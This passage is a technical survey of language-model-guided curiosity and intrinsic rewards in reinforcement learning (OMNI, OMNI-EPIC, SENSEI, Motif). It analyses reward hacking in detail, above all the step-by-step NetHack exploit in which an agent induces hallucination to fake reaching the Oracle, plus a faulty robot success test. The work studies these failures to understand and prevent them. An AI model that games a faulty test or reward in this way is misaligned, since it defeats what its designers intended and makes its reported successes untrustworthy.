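The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 5 to 10 percent counts as progress of 0.18, while a rise from 85 to 90 percent counts as less than 0.01. Step 3 uses the absolute difference, so a falling success rate also counts as progress, and the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.

The labelling in step 5 starts with the task on which the agent succeeds most often, which OMNI always labels as interesting. The prompt lists this task as one the agent does well, and the language model identifies which of the others are now boring. OMNI sets those aside, adds the remaining task with the highest success rate to the list and prompts the model again, until every task has a label. Each round mainly tests whether a task differs enough from those already on the list.

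Here is an example with three tasks and invented success rates.

| Task | Success rate, gradual and recent | Learning progress | Chance of practice, learning progress only | Label | Chance of practice, OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 90%, 90% | 0 | 14% | Interesting | 22% |
| Collect 3 wood | 20%, 30% | 0.10 | 35% | Boring | 0.05% |
| Make wood pickaxe | 5%, 10% | 0.18 | 51% | Interesting | 78% |

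The weights after step 4 are 0.22, 0.53 and 0.76. OMNI cuts the middle weight to about 0.0005, and that task's share of practice goes to the other two. Collecting wood still gets some practice because the sigmoid never reaches zero, and the remaining weight is a large share in a set of only three tasks.

### What the agents learned

Zhang and colleagues compared OMNI with choosing tasks by learning progress alone and with choosing them at random. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20 percent in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60 percent in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen.

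| Tasks | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

For Crafter, the researchers removed the need to survive and chose 15 tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the interesting ones with a number attached, such as collecting from 2 to 10 pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were out of reach, and the agent automatically failed them. An agent choosing tasks at random therefore spent about 91 percent of its attempts on tasks it could never complete, so choosing by learning progress alone is the more useful comparison.

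OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, roughly 68 compared with 46 for learning progress, although it seldom practised them. An agent that can build tables and tools has probably also learned to gather several pieces of wood.

BabyAI has 1,364 tasks, each a sequence of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. Most were too hard for every method, and OMNI's average success rate was 0.75 percent. Dai and colleagues found a language model's comparisons useless in this same grid world because the prompt left out the mission. OMNI avoids this problem by prompting the language model about the missions themselves and leaving the individual moves to the agent.

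The researchers also replaced the language model with a hand-made judge that gave full weight to the tasks they considered interesting. These were the 15 chosen tasks in Crafter and the single instructions in BabyAI. OMNI performed almost as well as the hand-made judge in both, and only one of the statistical comparisons found a significant difference.

### Who decided what was boring

That near tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues chose what counted as boring and also showed GPT-3 how to recognise it. In each of the three worked examples in the Crafter prompt, a task is boring if it repeats a mastered task with the same or a different number, and interesting otherwise. GPT-3 could do well by copying this pattern, without any broader sense of what interests people.

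Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler method that grouped tasks by the sentence embeddings of their names, the lists of numbers that ELLM also uses to compare phrases, and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. On these tasks, it matched OMNI on every measure over 30 million steps.

The language model did better than the embeddings when the researchers added combinations, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The embeddings tended to overrate the novelty of combinations because combinations have long, unusual names. They also treated "collect coal" as similar to "collect wood", even though it requires a new skill. In this test, agents learned 67 tasks from learning progress alone, 96 with OMNI and 101 with the hand-made judge. The published Crafter prompt has no examples of combinations, so this test is better evidence of the model's own knowledge.

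In a third set of tasks, the researchers added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and GPT-3 wrongly labelled them boring. Unlike a person, these agents start with no knowledge of English and must learn each phrase separately. OMNI learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 learned with learning progress alone and far fewer than the 389 learned with the hand-made judge. Once the prompt explained that the agent treats synonyms as unrelated, OMNI learned 393. In a preliminary check, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also corrected their labels when given the agent's different success rates on synonymous tasks.

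Counting all learned tasks partly answers the objection about the choice of boring tasks, because a repeat counts as much as a new tool. OMNI's lead of 82 to 55 therefore does not depend on the researchers' view of what is interesting. The mix of tasks still matters, because a language model that removes repeats will help most where the designers have added many of them.

### Tasks without a fixed list

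AI2-THOR has no list of tasks to label, so GPT-4 invents them. Its prompt describes the kitchen and lists what the agent does well and what it has tried without success. GPT-4 proposes three new tasks at a time and writes a test for each as a sequence of conditions. For "Slice the potato with the knife", the potato must come into view, then the knife, and then the potato must be sliced. The test does not check that the knife did the slicing. When a language model writes the test as well as choosing the task, its mistakes can lead to the agent being rewarded for a task it has not completed.

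The comparison with the other methods is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues scored each method only on tasks it had sampled. The other two methods drew random sequences of up to ten conditions, such as breaking an egg before moving a potato to the sink and slicing some bread, whereas GPT-4 could suggest a task as simple as finding the coffee machine.

OMNI's 13 learned tasks therefore show that GPT-4 proposed things this agent could learn, which random generation seldom did. They don't show that OMNI's agent was more capable than the others, or that GPT-4's judgement of what is interesting made the difference. Evaluating all the agents on the same set of tasks would test whether OMNI's was more capable. Testing the effect of GPT-4's judgement would require a version in which it still proposes learnable tasks but doesn't try to make them interesting.

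### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, built such a version for comparison. Their system extends OMNI by having language models write the whole environment in code, including the objects, the reward and the test for success. It works in a cycle:

1. A language model reads a few related tasks from an archive of successes and failures and proposes a new one in words.
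2. A language model writes the code for the task in a physics simulator, with up to five attempts to fix errors that stop the code from running.
3. A second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not interestingly new.
4. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from the policy it learned for the most similar completed task.
5. The success test decides the outcome. The system rewrites a failed task a limited number of times before storing it as a failure.

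In one published run, the robot completed 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only 1 task. The system also used failures sensibly. After the robot failed to cross a field of obstacles, the next version of the task had fewer obstacles.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that left the request for interesting tasks out of the prompts and skipped the second check. The full system produced more varied tasks, measured by how widely their embeddings spread. It also produced more new tasks that were learnable, eventually solved and judged interesting. A language model made that last judgement, so the count is biased towards a system that has already filtered its tasks with a similar judge. The measure of variety doesn't have this problem, but it came from three runs per method in which the researchers assumed the robot could learn every task.

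In a study with 50 participants, people agreed 72.7 percent of the time with the success test about whether the robot had succeeded. This figure does not measure whether the task was interesting.

One task in the published code has a faulty success test. The robot is supposed to push a cube into a target zone, but the test measures the robot's distance from the zone, not the cube's, so a robot that drives in without the cube passes. The reward has the same error, and it adds 5 for every step the robot spends in the zone.

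The task just before it in the same run is nearly identical, with a cube, zone and floor of the same sizes. The second task may be a revision of the first, since the system rewrites tasks that the robot fails. If it isn't, the check for interest accepted the kind of trivial variation it was meant to reject.

### Paying the agent for interest

In SENSEI, Sancaktar and colleagues reward the agent for reaching the kinds of scene that GPT-4 picked as more interesting when it compared images.

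The prompt for the robot-arm experiments listed holding an object, opening the drawer and building a stack as interesting, and stretching the arm without touching anything as uninteresting. The robot handled the objects about as often without these hints, when GPT-4 first described the scene for itself and then used that description to compare images. The researchers did help GPT-4 in another way, by using a hand-written rule to select image pairs with a clear contrast for it to label.

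SENSEI's robot interacted with most objects more often than a robot that only sought out uncertainty. The second robot mostly stretched its arm. In MiniHack, agents that started with SENSEI's world model from practice learned the key-and-door and key-and-chest tasks faster than agents that started from scratch.

GPT-4 compared less well with a hand-written rule in SENSEI than the language models did in OMNI. The robot interacted with objects more often when the rule supplied the labels than when GPT-4 did. Judging a robot's behaviour from a still image is harder than spotting a repeated task name. Errors also matter more in SENSEI, because the agent collects the reward at every step.

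The robot's behaviour was sensitive to the balance between interest and uncertainty. In the main robot experiment, SENSEI rewards only interest until the predicted interest reaches roughly the top quarter of recent values. Above that level, it cuts the weight on interest to a tenth and adds the full bonus for uncertainty. With the weights fixed in favour of interest, the robot mostly interacted with the drawer, the buttons and one block. With no bonus for uncertainty, it kept to the same few objects, most of them close to its starting position, because they already gave it a high reward.

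### The failure that OMNI's authors expect

Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to fail once something optimises against it. They cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If developers fine-tune a task generator to produce tasks that the model rates as interesting, the generator may eventually produce descriptions that the model rates highly but that lead to dull or useless practice.

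OMNI puts little of this pressure on its own model, because the Crafter and BabyAI task lists are fixed and the agent gets no reward for choosing an interesting task. OMNI-EPIC discards proposals that fail its second check, but it does not train the generator to pass that check, which removed only one task in the published run.

SENSEI comes closer, because its agent trains directly on learned judgments of interest. Without a bonus for uncertainty, the agent hovered beside the chest. This was reward hacking, but it only partly matches the prediction. GPT-4 was right that holding the key beside the chest is promising. The fault was that the agent kept earning reward for the same situation. The failure that Zhang and colleagues have in mind would involve tasks or scenes that the model rates more and more highly while people find them no more interesting than before.

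The distinction matters for open-endedness with human feedback, a remedy that Zhang and colleagues proposed but did not test. People would rate the model's choices, developers would fine-tune the model on those ratings, and the process would repeat as needed. This could correct a model whose idea of what is interesting had drifted from people's. It would do little for the agent at the chest, because people would probably rate that scene highly too. An episodic count or a bonus that shrinks with familiarity addresses that problem more directly.

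### Whether people and models find the same things interesting

Human feedback also depends on people having reasonably stable opinions. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people with some college mathematics to rate how interesting and difficult they found problems from a set of 18, mostly based on school competitions. They asked 12 language models the same questions.

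The models predicted the average human rating fairly well. The squared correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 across models. Two halves of the human group had a squared correlation of 0.72 with each other, so the best models predicted the ratings about as well as another group of people would.

The models were much worse at reproducing the disagreement among people. Mishra and colleagues measured how far the ratings in one group would have to move, on average, to match the spread of ratings in another. On a scale of 0 to 100, the distance was 9.5 points between two halves of the human group, 12.4 between people and the closest model, and about 21 between people and GPT-5. Pooling several models brought the distance down to the human level. The models also gave different reasons from people for finding a problem interesting.

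Most models' ratings of interest were closely correlated with their ratings of difficulty. The squared correlation between the two was 0.47 for the average person and 0.9 or higher for the reasoning models. A similar tendency would be unhelpful in OMNI, where learning progress already accounts for difficulty. A model that mainly gives higher ratings to harder tasks would add little information and might favour tasks that are still too hard for the agent.

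*Visual Interestingness Decoded* (Abdullahu and Grabner, 2025) compared GPT-4o's choices with those of five people on each of 2,500 pairs of photographs. When asked about one photograph at a time, both people and the model called nearly everything interesting, which supports SENSEI's choice to ask for comparisons. But in 36 percent of the pairs, GPT-4o chose the photograph shown second, even when the order was swapped.

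With those pairs removed, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of people 66.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement rose to 73.8 percent where at least four of the five people made the same choice.

A model's preference for whichever image comes second would add noise to labels like SENSEI's. Asking again from another camera angle does not remove this noise if the order stays the same, because the model can answer "second" both times. Asking again with the images swapped would reveal the preference.

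Neither study used tasks for a learning agent, where usefulness matters more than it does in a photograph. But they suggest that people disagree a good deal about what is interesting. A system that relies on one model, or on feedback from a few people, will reflect a narrower range of tastes than the phrase "what people find interesting" implies.

### Whether interest is enough for curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that curiosity requires something that a fixed language model lacks. Their main target is the language model agent that tries varied actions and keeps notes but never improves its predictions of the world. They reserve the word "curious" for a system that meets four conditions:

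- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during an episode because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly by where it expects its predictions to improve.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its working memory.

For open-ended curiosity, they add a fifth criterion, that the system decides for itself what to investigate. They cite SENSEI as a good example of the first four because it trains a world model and seeks out situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. SENSEI falls short of the fifth because what counts as interesting is fixed before exploration begins.

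OMNI would probably not qualify. Learning progress measures recent improvement in the agent's success rate. It does not measure improvement in the agent's predictions or estimate what the agent would learn next. The labels change as the agent gains skills, but only because the prompt changes. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that new text in a prompt can improve a language model's predictions, but they object that this alone does not make the system seek out informative actions, and that the improvement disappears when the text is removed.

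The experiments support part of the argument. SENSEI's agent got stuck when its only reward was for interest, and adding a bonus for uncertainty got it moving again. The bonus rewards the agent for what it can still learn, which gives it a reason to leave a familiar place, even an interesting one.

But expected improvement is a poor guide on its own. The robot that sought only uncertainty had a world model that learned from experience, and it spent most of its time stretching its arm. In Crafter, learning progress led agents to keep practising repeats, and filtering those out raised the number of tasks learned from 55 to 82. Uncertainty and learning progress indicate where an agent can learn, but not whether the result is worth having.

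Expected improvement is also hard to measure. Amayuelas and colleagues point to WorldLLM, a system that refines written hypotheses about its environment. It worked best when its reward was simple prediction error. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because its estimates of that progress were unreliable.

One proposed test, which could be applied to any of these agents, offers the agent a choice between actions that are about equally useful for its task, one of which would teach it more. A curious agent should prefer the more informative action, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the intrinsic reward.

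## How a combined reward led a NetHack agent to hallucinate its goal

On the oracle task, agents trained on both Motif's intrinsic reward and the task reward succeeded in about 30 percent of episodes. The Oracle lives between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon, but Klissarov and colleagues found that the successful agents almost never went past the first level and instead got the reward by making the hero hallucinate.

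In NetHack, hallucination is a temporary condition of the hero, like blindness, and is unrelated to the false statements called hallucinations in language models. A hallucinating hero sees each monster as a randomly chosen creature, and the creature shown keeps changing. The oracle task's software checks the same screen that the player sees. If the Oracle's symbol appears next to the hero, the software marks the task complete and gives the reward, whatever creature is really there.

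### The exploit step by step

Klissarov and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with a series of game screens:

1. The agent survives for thousands of steps until it meets a yellow mold, a monster that the map shows as the letter F.
2. It kills the yellow mold.
3. It eats the corpse at once, which makes the hero hallucinate.
4. It finds another monster and stays close without attacking, even if the monster attacks the hero.
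5. The monster's appearance changes, in this case to a yeti. If it changes to the Oracle before the hero dies or the hallucination ends, the agent receives the task reward.

The agent cannot memorise where to find a yellow mold, because the game generates a new dungeon for every episode and has hundreds of kinds of monster. It has to survive until it finds a yellow mold, then carry out the other steps in order. Since the real Oracle is never on the first level, nearly all of the 30 percent must come from this route.

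Pierluca D'Oro, who led the Motif project with Martin Klissarov, described the case in an online forum post, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (2023). *Wireheading* means interfering with the signal that a reward depends on instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. The agent used an ordinary feature of the game to change the picture that the reward program checks, without altering the program itself.

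One reader of the post doubted that the trick could work so often. If NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster and each is equally likely to appear, the chance of seeing the Oracle at least once in n turns is

1 − (1 − 1/385)ⁿ.

This reaches 30 percent only after 137 turns, or 207 turns if the game has 580 kinds of monster. The hallucination lasts about 200 turns, and a beginner's hero is unlikely to survive that long next to a hostile monster.

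One of Motif's lead authors then found the explanation by looking more closely at the agent's play. Pressing the Enter key changes the hallucinated appearances without letting any game time pass, so the monster cannot attack. The agent stands next to the monster and presses Enter until the Oracle appears. With 385 equally likely appearances, about 900 presses give a 90 percent chance of success. Most failures therefore probably happened earlier, because the hero died or never met a yellow mold.

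Another change to the software may have helped the agent survive the wait, since a hero that stays on the first level eventually starves without enough food. The original controls did not let the agent eat most of the food it carried, so Klissarov and colleagues added an action for eating a random item from its pack.

### Changing the success test

Klissarov and colleagues also created a version of the task, oracle-sober, that gives a reward only if the hero is next to the Oracle and not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved it, but less often than the original task. The researchers describe this performance as satisfactory and show it as a learning curve, but don't state a success rate in the text. Agents with only the intrinsic reward did slightly better than the comparison methods.

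The labelling prompt and the intrinsic reward were the same in both versions of the task. An agent could therefore learn enough from Motif's reward to solve the stricter version, and the agents on the original version probably hallucinated because that was easier. Klissarov and colleagues do not describe how the agents played oracle-sober. The new test rules out hallucination, but not necessarily other shortcuts.

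The Oracle lives in only one of the two branches that lead down, so the researchers expected that a more specific prompt could raise the success rate by favouring that branch. In their later MaestroMotif experiments, a Motif agent trained on a reward derived from a description of the task reached the Oracle's level in only 2 percent of episodes. This gives little support to the idea, though the test was harder because that agent had no task reward.

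### Rewording the prompt

A second experiment kept the original success test and changed the wording of the labelling prompt. Both prompts told Llama 2 to favour play that raises the score. They differed in smaller ways:

- The original called the two texts "descriptions", while the new prompt called them "messages".
- The new prompt asked for the meaning and obvious effect of each message, using only factual information.
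- It also asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty.
- The final question asked which message was most likely to show improvement toward the goal.

With the reward from the new prompt, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the Oracle as intended. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the new wording changes some of the labels, which changes the reward and therefore the behaviour the agent learns. On the score task, the same rewording made no significant difference, perhaps because many styles of play can earn a high score.

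The forum post says that the misalignment appears only with some prompt wordings, based on a comparison of two wordings, one of which led to the exploit. Because training is partly random, two reward models fitted to the same labels might also lead to different behaviour. Fitting several reward models for each prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

The table brings together the results for the different rewards, success tests and prompts.

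| Rewards | What the task reward requires | Labelling prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | The Oracle's symbol next to the hero | None | Never finds the Oracle |
| Intrinsic reward only | No task reward | Original | Never finds the Oracle |
| Both | The Oracle's symbol next to the hero | Original | About 30% success, nearly all by hallucinating |
| Both | The same, with the hero not hallucinating | Original | Succeeds, but less often |
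| Both | The Oracle's symbol next to the hero | Reworded | Learns to descend to the Oracle |

### Whether each reward was aligned on its own

Klissarov and colleagues call the phenomenon *misalignment by composition*, which they define as misaligned behaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, each of which leads to aligned behaviour when optimised alone. Behaviour is aligned when it matches what people intended. Their introduction gives a weaker definition, in which only the intrinsic reward has to be aligned and an agent optimising the combined reward is misaligned with respect to the task.

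The stronger definition requires the task reward to be aligned by itself, and there is little evidence that it is. In an article for Mila, a research institute in Quebec, Klissarov and colleagues report that an agent trained with only the task reward never finds the Oracle. The forum post describes this agent as aligned but incompetent. But the agent never received the task reward, so it had no chance to learn what that reward encourages, and its failure cannot show whether the reward is safe for a more capable agent.

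The success test was faulty even before anyone added an intrinsic reward. Suppose one policy finds the real Oracle in 2 percent of episodes, while another hallucinates it in 30 percent. Ignoring discounting, the second policy earns 15 times as much task reward on average, although only the first ever achieves the intended goal. The task reward is therefore hackable with respect to that goal, as Skalse and colleagues define the term.

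The other premise, that the intrinsic reward is aligned by itself, has more support. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on it played more like people than agents trained on the game score did. But they judged the agent trained on the combined reward by a different standard, whether it did the oracle task as intended. An agent with only the intrinsic reward also fails that task.

Klissarov and colleagues do not report whether agents with only the intrinsic reward also ate yellow molds. If they often did, part of the exploit was present before the researchers added the task reward.

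The weaker definition fits the evidence better. In training, adding a generally sensible intrinsic reward to this task reward produced an agent that cheated at the task, and neither reward produced that behaviour alone. This does not establish that both rewards were sound and that only combining them caused the problem.

### How two harmless rewards can favour an exploit

Two rewards that are harmless separately can favour an exploit when added together. In this invented example, an agent has three ways to play. It gets the intrinsic reward for exploration and combat, and the task reward for reaching a goal, but the test for reaching the goal sometimes accepts a decoy. The numbers are average rewards per episode.

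| Way of playing | Intrinsic reward | Task reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore widely without reaching the goal | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hurry to the real goal | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Explore near the start, then use the decoy | 7 | 8 | **15** |

Exploring widely is the best choice under the intrinsic reward alone, while hurrying to the real goal is best under the task reward alone, because the decoy works less reliably. When the rewards are added, the decoy becomes the best choice because it earns a good amount of both, even though it comes second under each. This example satisfies the stronger definition of misalignment by composition, even for an agent that always finds the best policy.

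The NetHack case probably works differently. Multiplying the task reward in the example by 10 changes the sums to 10, 102 and 87, so the real goal has the highest total. Klissarov and colleagues also gave the task reward a large weight. Success on the oracle task added 500 to their sum, while a message with a normalised value of 1.2 added 0.12. With these weights, the agent has little reason to accept a much lower chance of task reward in exchange for more intrinsic reward.

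An agent that cannot yet reach the real goal is a better match for NetHack. If the middle row of the table is unavailable, the decoy earns more reward, by 15 to 10 under the sum and by 8 to 0 under the task reward alone. The task reward then seems harmless only as long as the agent trained on it never discovers the decoy.

This explanation has to account for the other two experiments, in which agents solved oracle-sober or learned to descend. Agents could therefore eventually learn the real route. But the learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward, so the first route an agent discovers has an advantage. Once hallucinating earns the reward fairly often, the agent has little reason to practise a dangerous journey that seldom succeeds. The intrinsic reward may have influenced the outcome by determining which route the agent discovered first.

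### Whether the intrinsic reward supplied more than skill

According to Klissarov and colleagues, the agent could exploit a weakness in the task reward mainly because Motif's reward had given it new abilities. An agent with only the task reward would have had to survive thousands of steps, kill a yellow mold, eat it and wait beside another monster before receiving any reward.

Another reader of the forum post asked whether the language model had suggested the hallucination strategy. Someone who had talked to one of the researchers replied that the agent had discovered it through reinforcement learning. This fits how Motif works, since Llama 2 only labelled pairs of messages, and did so before the agent's training began.

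But a reward can encourage part of an exploit without anyone planning it. Klissarov and colleagues listed about twenty of the messages that Motif's reward model scores highest. Two are questions about whether to eat a corpse, one of a sewer rat and the other of a partly eaten rothe, a horned animal. The game displays such a question when the hero tries to eat while standing on a corpse. Motif rewards the agent as soon as the question appears, whether or not the hero then eats.

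A yellow mold's corpse would prompt almost the same question, so the reward model probably gives that question a high value too. Because the monster's name differs, the episodic count would treat the question as a new message, and the agent would receive the full reward. An agent rewarded this way would learn to try eating each new kind of corpse and would eventually eat a yellow mold. This causal link is an inference, because the published list contains no message about a yellow mold, and Klissarov and colleagues did not test whether the corpse messages contributed to the exploit.

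The intrinsic reward also encourages the agent to kill the yellow mold, since several messages about killing monsters are near the top of the list. But it discourages the last part of the exploit, because the agent gives up the intrinsic reward for hitting and killing the next monster by sparing it. The agent must have learned to wait from the task reward. It is therefore plausible that the intrinsic reward made hallucination more likely, and that the agent then learned what to do while hallucinating from the task reward.

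Hallucination may also have brought the agent extra intrinsic reward. During hallucination, NetHack randomises monsters' names in its messages as well as their appearance on the map, so two bites from the same rat could produce a message about a dragon and then one about a unicorn. Each new name could earn the full reward again.

One comparison method limits how much the reward for randomised names can explain. It replaced Llama 2's judgments with a value of 1 for every message, so it would also have rewarded the agent for those names. Even with the task reward added, that agent made no meaningful progress on the oracle task. Llama 2's preferences therefore seem to have mattered, either by teaching the agent to survive or by also leading it to eat corpses.

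The list of least preferred messages includes "Everything looks SO boring now.", which NetHack prints when a hallucination wears off. Llama 2 seems to have treated the hero's recovery as a bad event, perhaps because it rated the message without the context of what had caused it. Motif sets low values to zero, so the message had no direct effect on the agent. If Motif had kept negative values, the agent would have lost reward whenever a hallucination ended.

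Researchers could test the role of the corpse messages with the published code, since Klissarov and colleagues also released the oracle-sober task and the labels from both the original and the reworded prompt. They could first check whether the labels from the original prompt rank the questions about corpses higher than those from the reworded prompt do. For a stronger test, they could set the value of those questions to zero and retrain the agents. If the new agents survived just as well but stopped hallucinating, the corpse messages would be a likely cause. If they still hallucinated as often, the explanation based on skill would gain support.

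### Where the fault lies

In the experiments, any one of four changes prevented the agent from learning the exploit: removing the intrinsic reward, removing the task reward, making the success test stricter or rewording the prompt.

The success test is nevertheless the clearest mistake, because it rewards something the task's designers did not want. Correcting it removed the reward for hallucinating and left the rest of the system unchanged. Rewording the prompt left the faulty test in place, so an agent trained with the new prompt could still have learned to hallucinate the Oracle if it had come across the method.

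The mistake was also hard to notice in advance, because the test had worked well enough for weaker agents, which never managed to pass it without completing the task. An intrinsic reward that improves an agent's general abilities also lets the agent reach situations that the designer of the task reward never considered, which is the strongest reason to examine how the rewards combine.

The boat in CoastRunners failed differently, because the added reward drew it away from the task. The NetHack agent pursued the task reward and even passed up some intrinsic reward to get it. Giving the added reward less weight would address the boat's problem more directly, but in NetHack it might prevent the exploit only by making the agent less capable.

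### Continued use of the oracle task

Zheng and colleagues mention that agents can solve the oracle task through reward hacking, but they kept it in their experiments with ONI for completeness and because the sparse reward still makes it difficult. They report success rates but don't describe how their agents succeeded.

This makes their comparison on the oracle task hard to interpret. ONI's classifier matched Motif on the other tasks but did less well on this one. Its agent may have been worse at finding the real Oracle or may have hallucinated less often. The same uncertainty affects their finding that Motif performs equally well with small and large Llama 3.1 models. Among the earlier Llama 2 models, agents trained with the largest one succeeded more consistently, but it used the original prompt, so they probably hallucinated more consistently.

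The agents in the ONI experiments had another possible route to the exploit. Their version of NetHack includes an action for drinking potions, and some potions cause hallucination. An agent that found such a potion would not need a yellow mold. Replaying the successful episodes and recording the dungeon level and the hero's condition would show whether any agents did this.

In the MaestroMotif experiments, Klissarov and colleagues replaced the oracle task with reaching Delphi, the level where the Oracle lives. They explain that a player must pass through Delphi to win the game but does not need to meet the Oracle. The change also avoids the faulty test. MaestroMotif trains without a task reward, so its results are not a further test of misalignment by composition.

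### Related work and the lack of a second case

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the hallucination exploit, or a second experiment that demonstrates misalignment by composition under that name. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the original case. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the phenomenon could also occur in chat agents, but they report no experiment with them, and their evidence comes from one task in one game.

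*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) warns that simply adding an auxiliary reward to a primary one can produce behaviour that conflicts with the primary reward. It proposes learning how to combine the two, so that training can ignore the auxiliary reward when it is harmful. This would not necessarily have prevented the NetHack exploit, because the method uses the primary reward as its guide, and in the oracle task the agent could earn that reward by hallucinating.

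*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines what happens when a reward partly confuses the value of a useful step with the value of the final goal. This is relevant to Motif because its reward for opening a door resembles an estimate of what may lie beyond the door. The mathematical example has three states: a neutral one that pays 0, a means that costs 1 and an end that pays M. Under the best policy, the average reward per step is

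r* = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε),

where ε is a small number that determines how much of its time the agent spends in the other two states. If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, the average is about 0.97.

Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the means a positive reward. The theorem states that severe misalignment follows when

r̂(2) > r̂(1) + ε · r̂(3),

where r̂(1), r̂(2) and r̂(3) are the mistaken rewards for the neutral state, the means and the end. If the neutral state still pays 0 and the end still pays 100, any reward above 1 for the means satisfies this condition. The agent then stays at the means, and its true average reward falls from 0.97 to −1. A fairly small mistake about the means is enough to keep the agent from ever reaching the end.

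SENSEI's agent came close to this failure when it got stuck at a useful intermediate step, hovering beside the chest instead of opening it. The agent in the oracle task went on to collect the final reward, which the software gave for the wrong event.

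## Combining intrinsic and task rewards without changing the goal

Adding an intrinsic reward can change which policy is best. The simplest precaution is to carefully choose the weights in the sum α₁ · r_int + α₂ · r_task. Other methods alter the intrinsic reward so that any policy that is best for the sum is also best for the task.

### The weights in Motif

On the staircase and oracle tasks, Klissarov and colleagues set the task weight to 10 and the intrinsic weight to 0.1. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, so a success adds 500 to the weighted sum, about as much as 4,200 messages with a normalised value of 1.2. The training program also multiplies every reward by 0.1, which leaves their ratio unchanged. They explain on their code page that the large task weight gives the agent an incentive to reach the goal.

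Training programs often limit the size of a single reward to keep learning stable. The published settings don't list such a limit, but one would reduce the ratio of the success reward to the reward for each message. For example, a limit of 10 would cut the scaled reward for success from 50 to 10, which equals the reward for about 830 messages.

Discounting narrows the gap much more. If γ is 0.999 and the goal is 5,000 steps away, the reward of 500 has a present value of only about 3.4, the same as 28 messages. Before the agent's first success, the task weight of ten has no effect, because the reward it multiplies is still zero.

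On the score task, the intrinsic and task rewards each had a weight of 0.1. When Klissarov and colleagues varied the task weight, the agents did best with a weight near 0.1. Larger weights lowered the score, eventually to the level of agents trained on the score alone.

This is surprising, because more weight on the score should not make the best policy worse at scoring. Let π be the best policy when the task weight is a, and π′ the best policy when it is a larger number b. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weights:

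J_int(π) + a · J_task(π) ≥ J_int(π′) + a · J_task(π′)

J_int(π′) + b · J_task(π′) ≥ J_int(π) + b · J_task(π)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the intrinsic terms gives (b − a) · (J_task(π′) − J_task(π)) ≥ 0, so π′ earns at least as much task reward as π. The comparison with the experiment is inexact because agents maximise a discounted score. Still, the most likely explanation is that Motif's agents were far from the best policy and that the intrinsic reward was helping them learn. A method that leaves the best policy unchanged can therefore make an agent perform worse if it reduces how much the intrinsic reward helps it learn.

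A weight that works well in one game may work badly in another. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried several weights for the RND novelty bonus in Atari games. One weight greatly improved results in *James Bond* but made them worse in *Yars' Revenge*.

### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of added reward never changes which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and rewards the agent for the change in potential when it moves to the next state s′:

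F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of N steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on the agent's starting state. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

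Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent stands at a closed door with stairs behind it. The potential is 2 with the door closed and 5 with it open, and reaching the stairs ends the episode.

| Route | Shaping reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door, take the stairs | 2.5, −5 | −2 |
| Wait, open the door, take the stairs | −0.2, 2.5, −5 | −2 |

The totals match, but the agent now gets a reward as soon as it opens the door, which can speed up learning. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, though designers seldom know these values in advance. With this potential, the shaped reward would average zero for the best action and less for any other, so the agent could recognise a good action from its immediate reward.

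The condition on the final potential matters in games where episodes end. If time ran out while the agent stood at the open door and the potential there still counted, the agent would keep part of that 5 and have a reason to end episodes in promising places without finishing the task. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues trace how earlier researchers found and fixed this problem in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024).

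### Why Motif's reward does not qualify

Suppose an agent opens a door and then closes it, returning to the state it started in. With a potential-based reward, and ignoring discounting, it gains 3 for opening the door and loses 3 for closing it. Motif only shrinks the reward for a repeated message, so if the opening message is worth 1.2 and closing the door earns nothing, the first loop earns 1.2 and the second earns 0.15. Motif never subtracts this reward later, so two policies that end in the same state can earn different totals.

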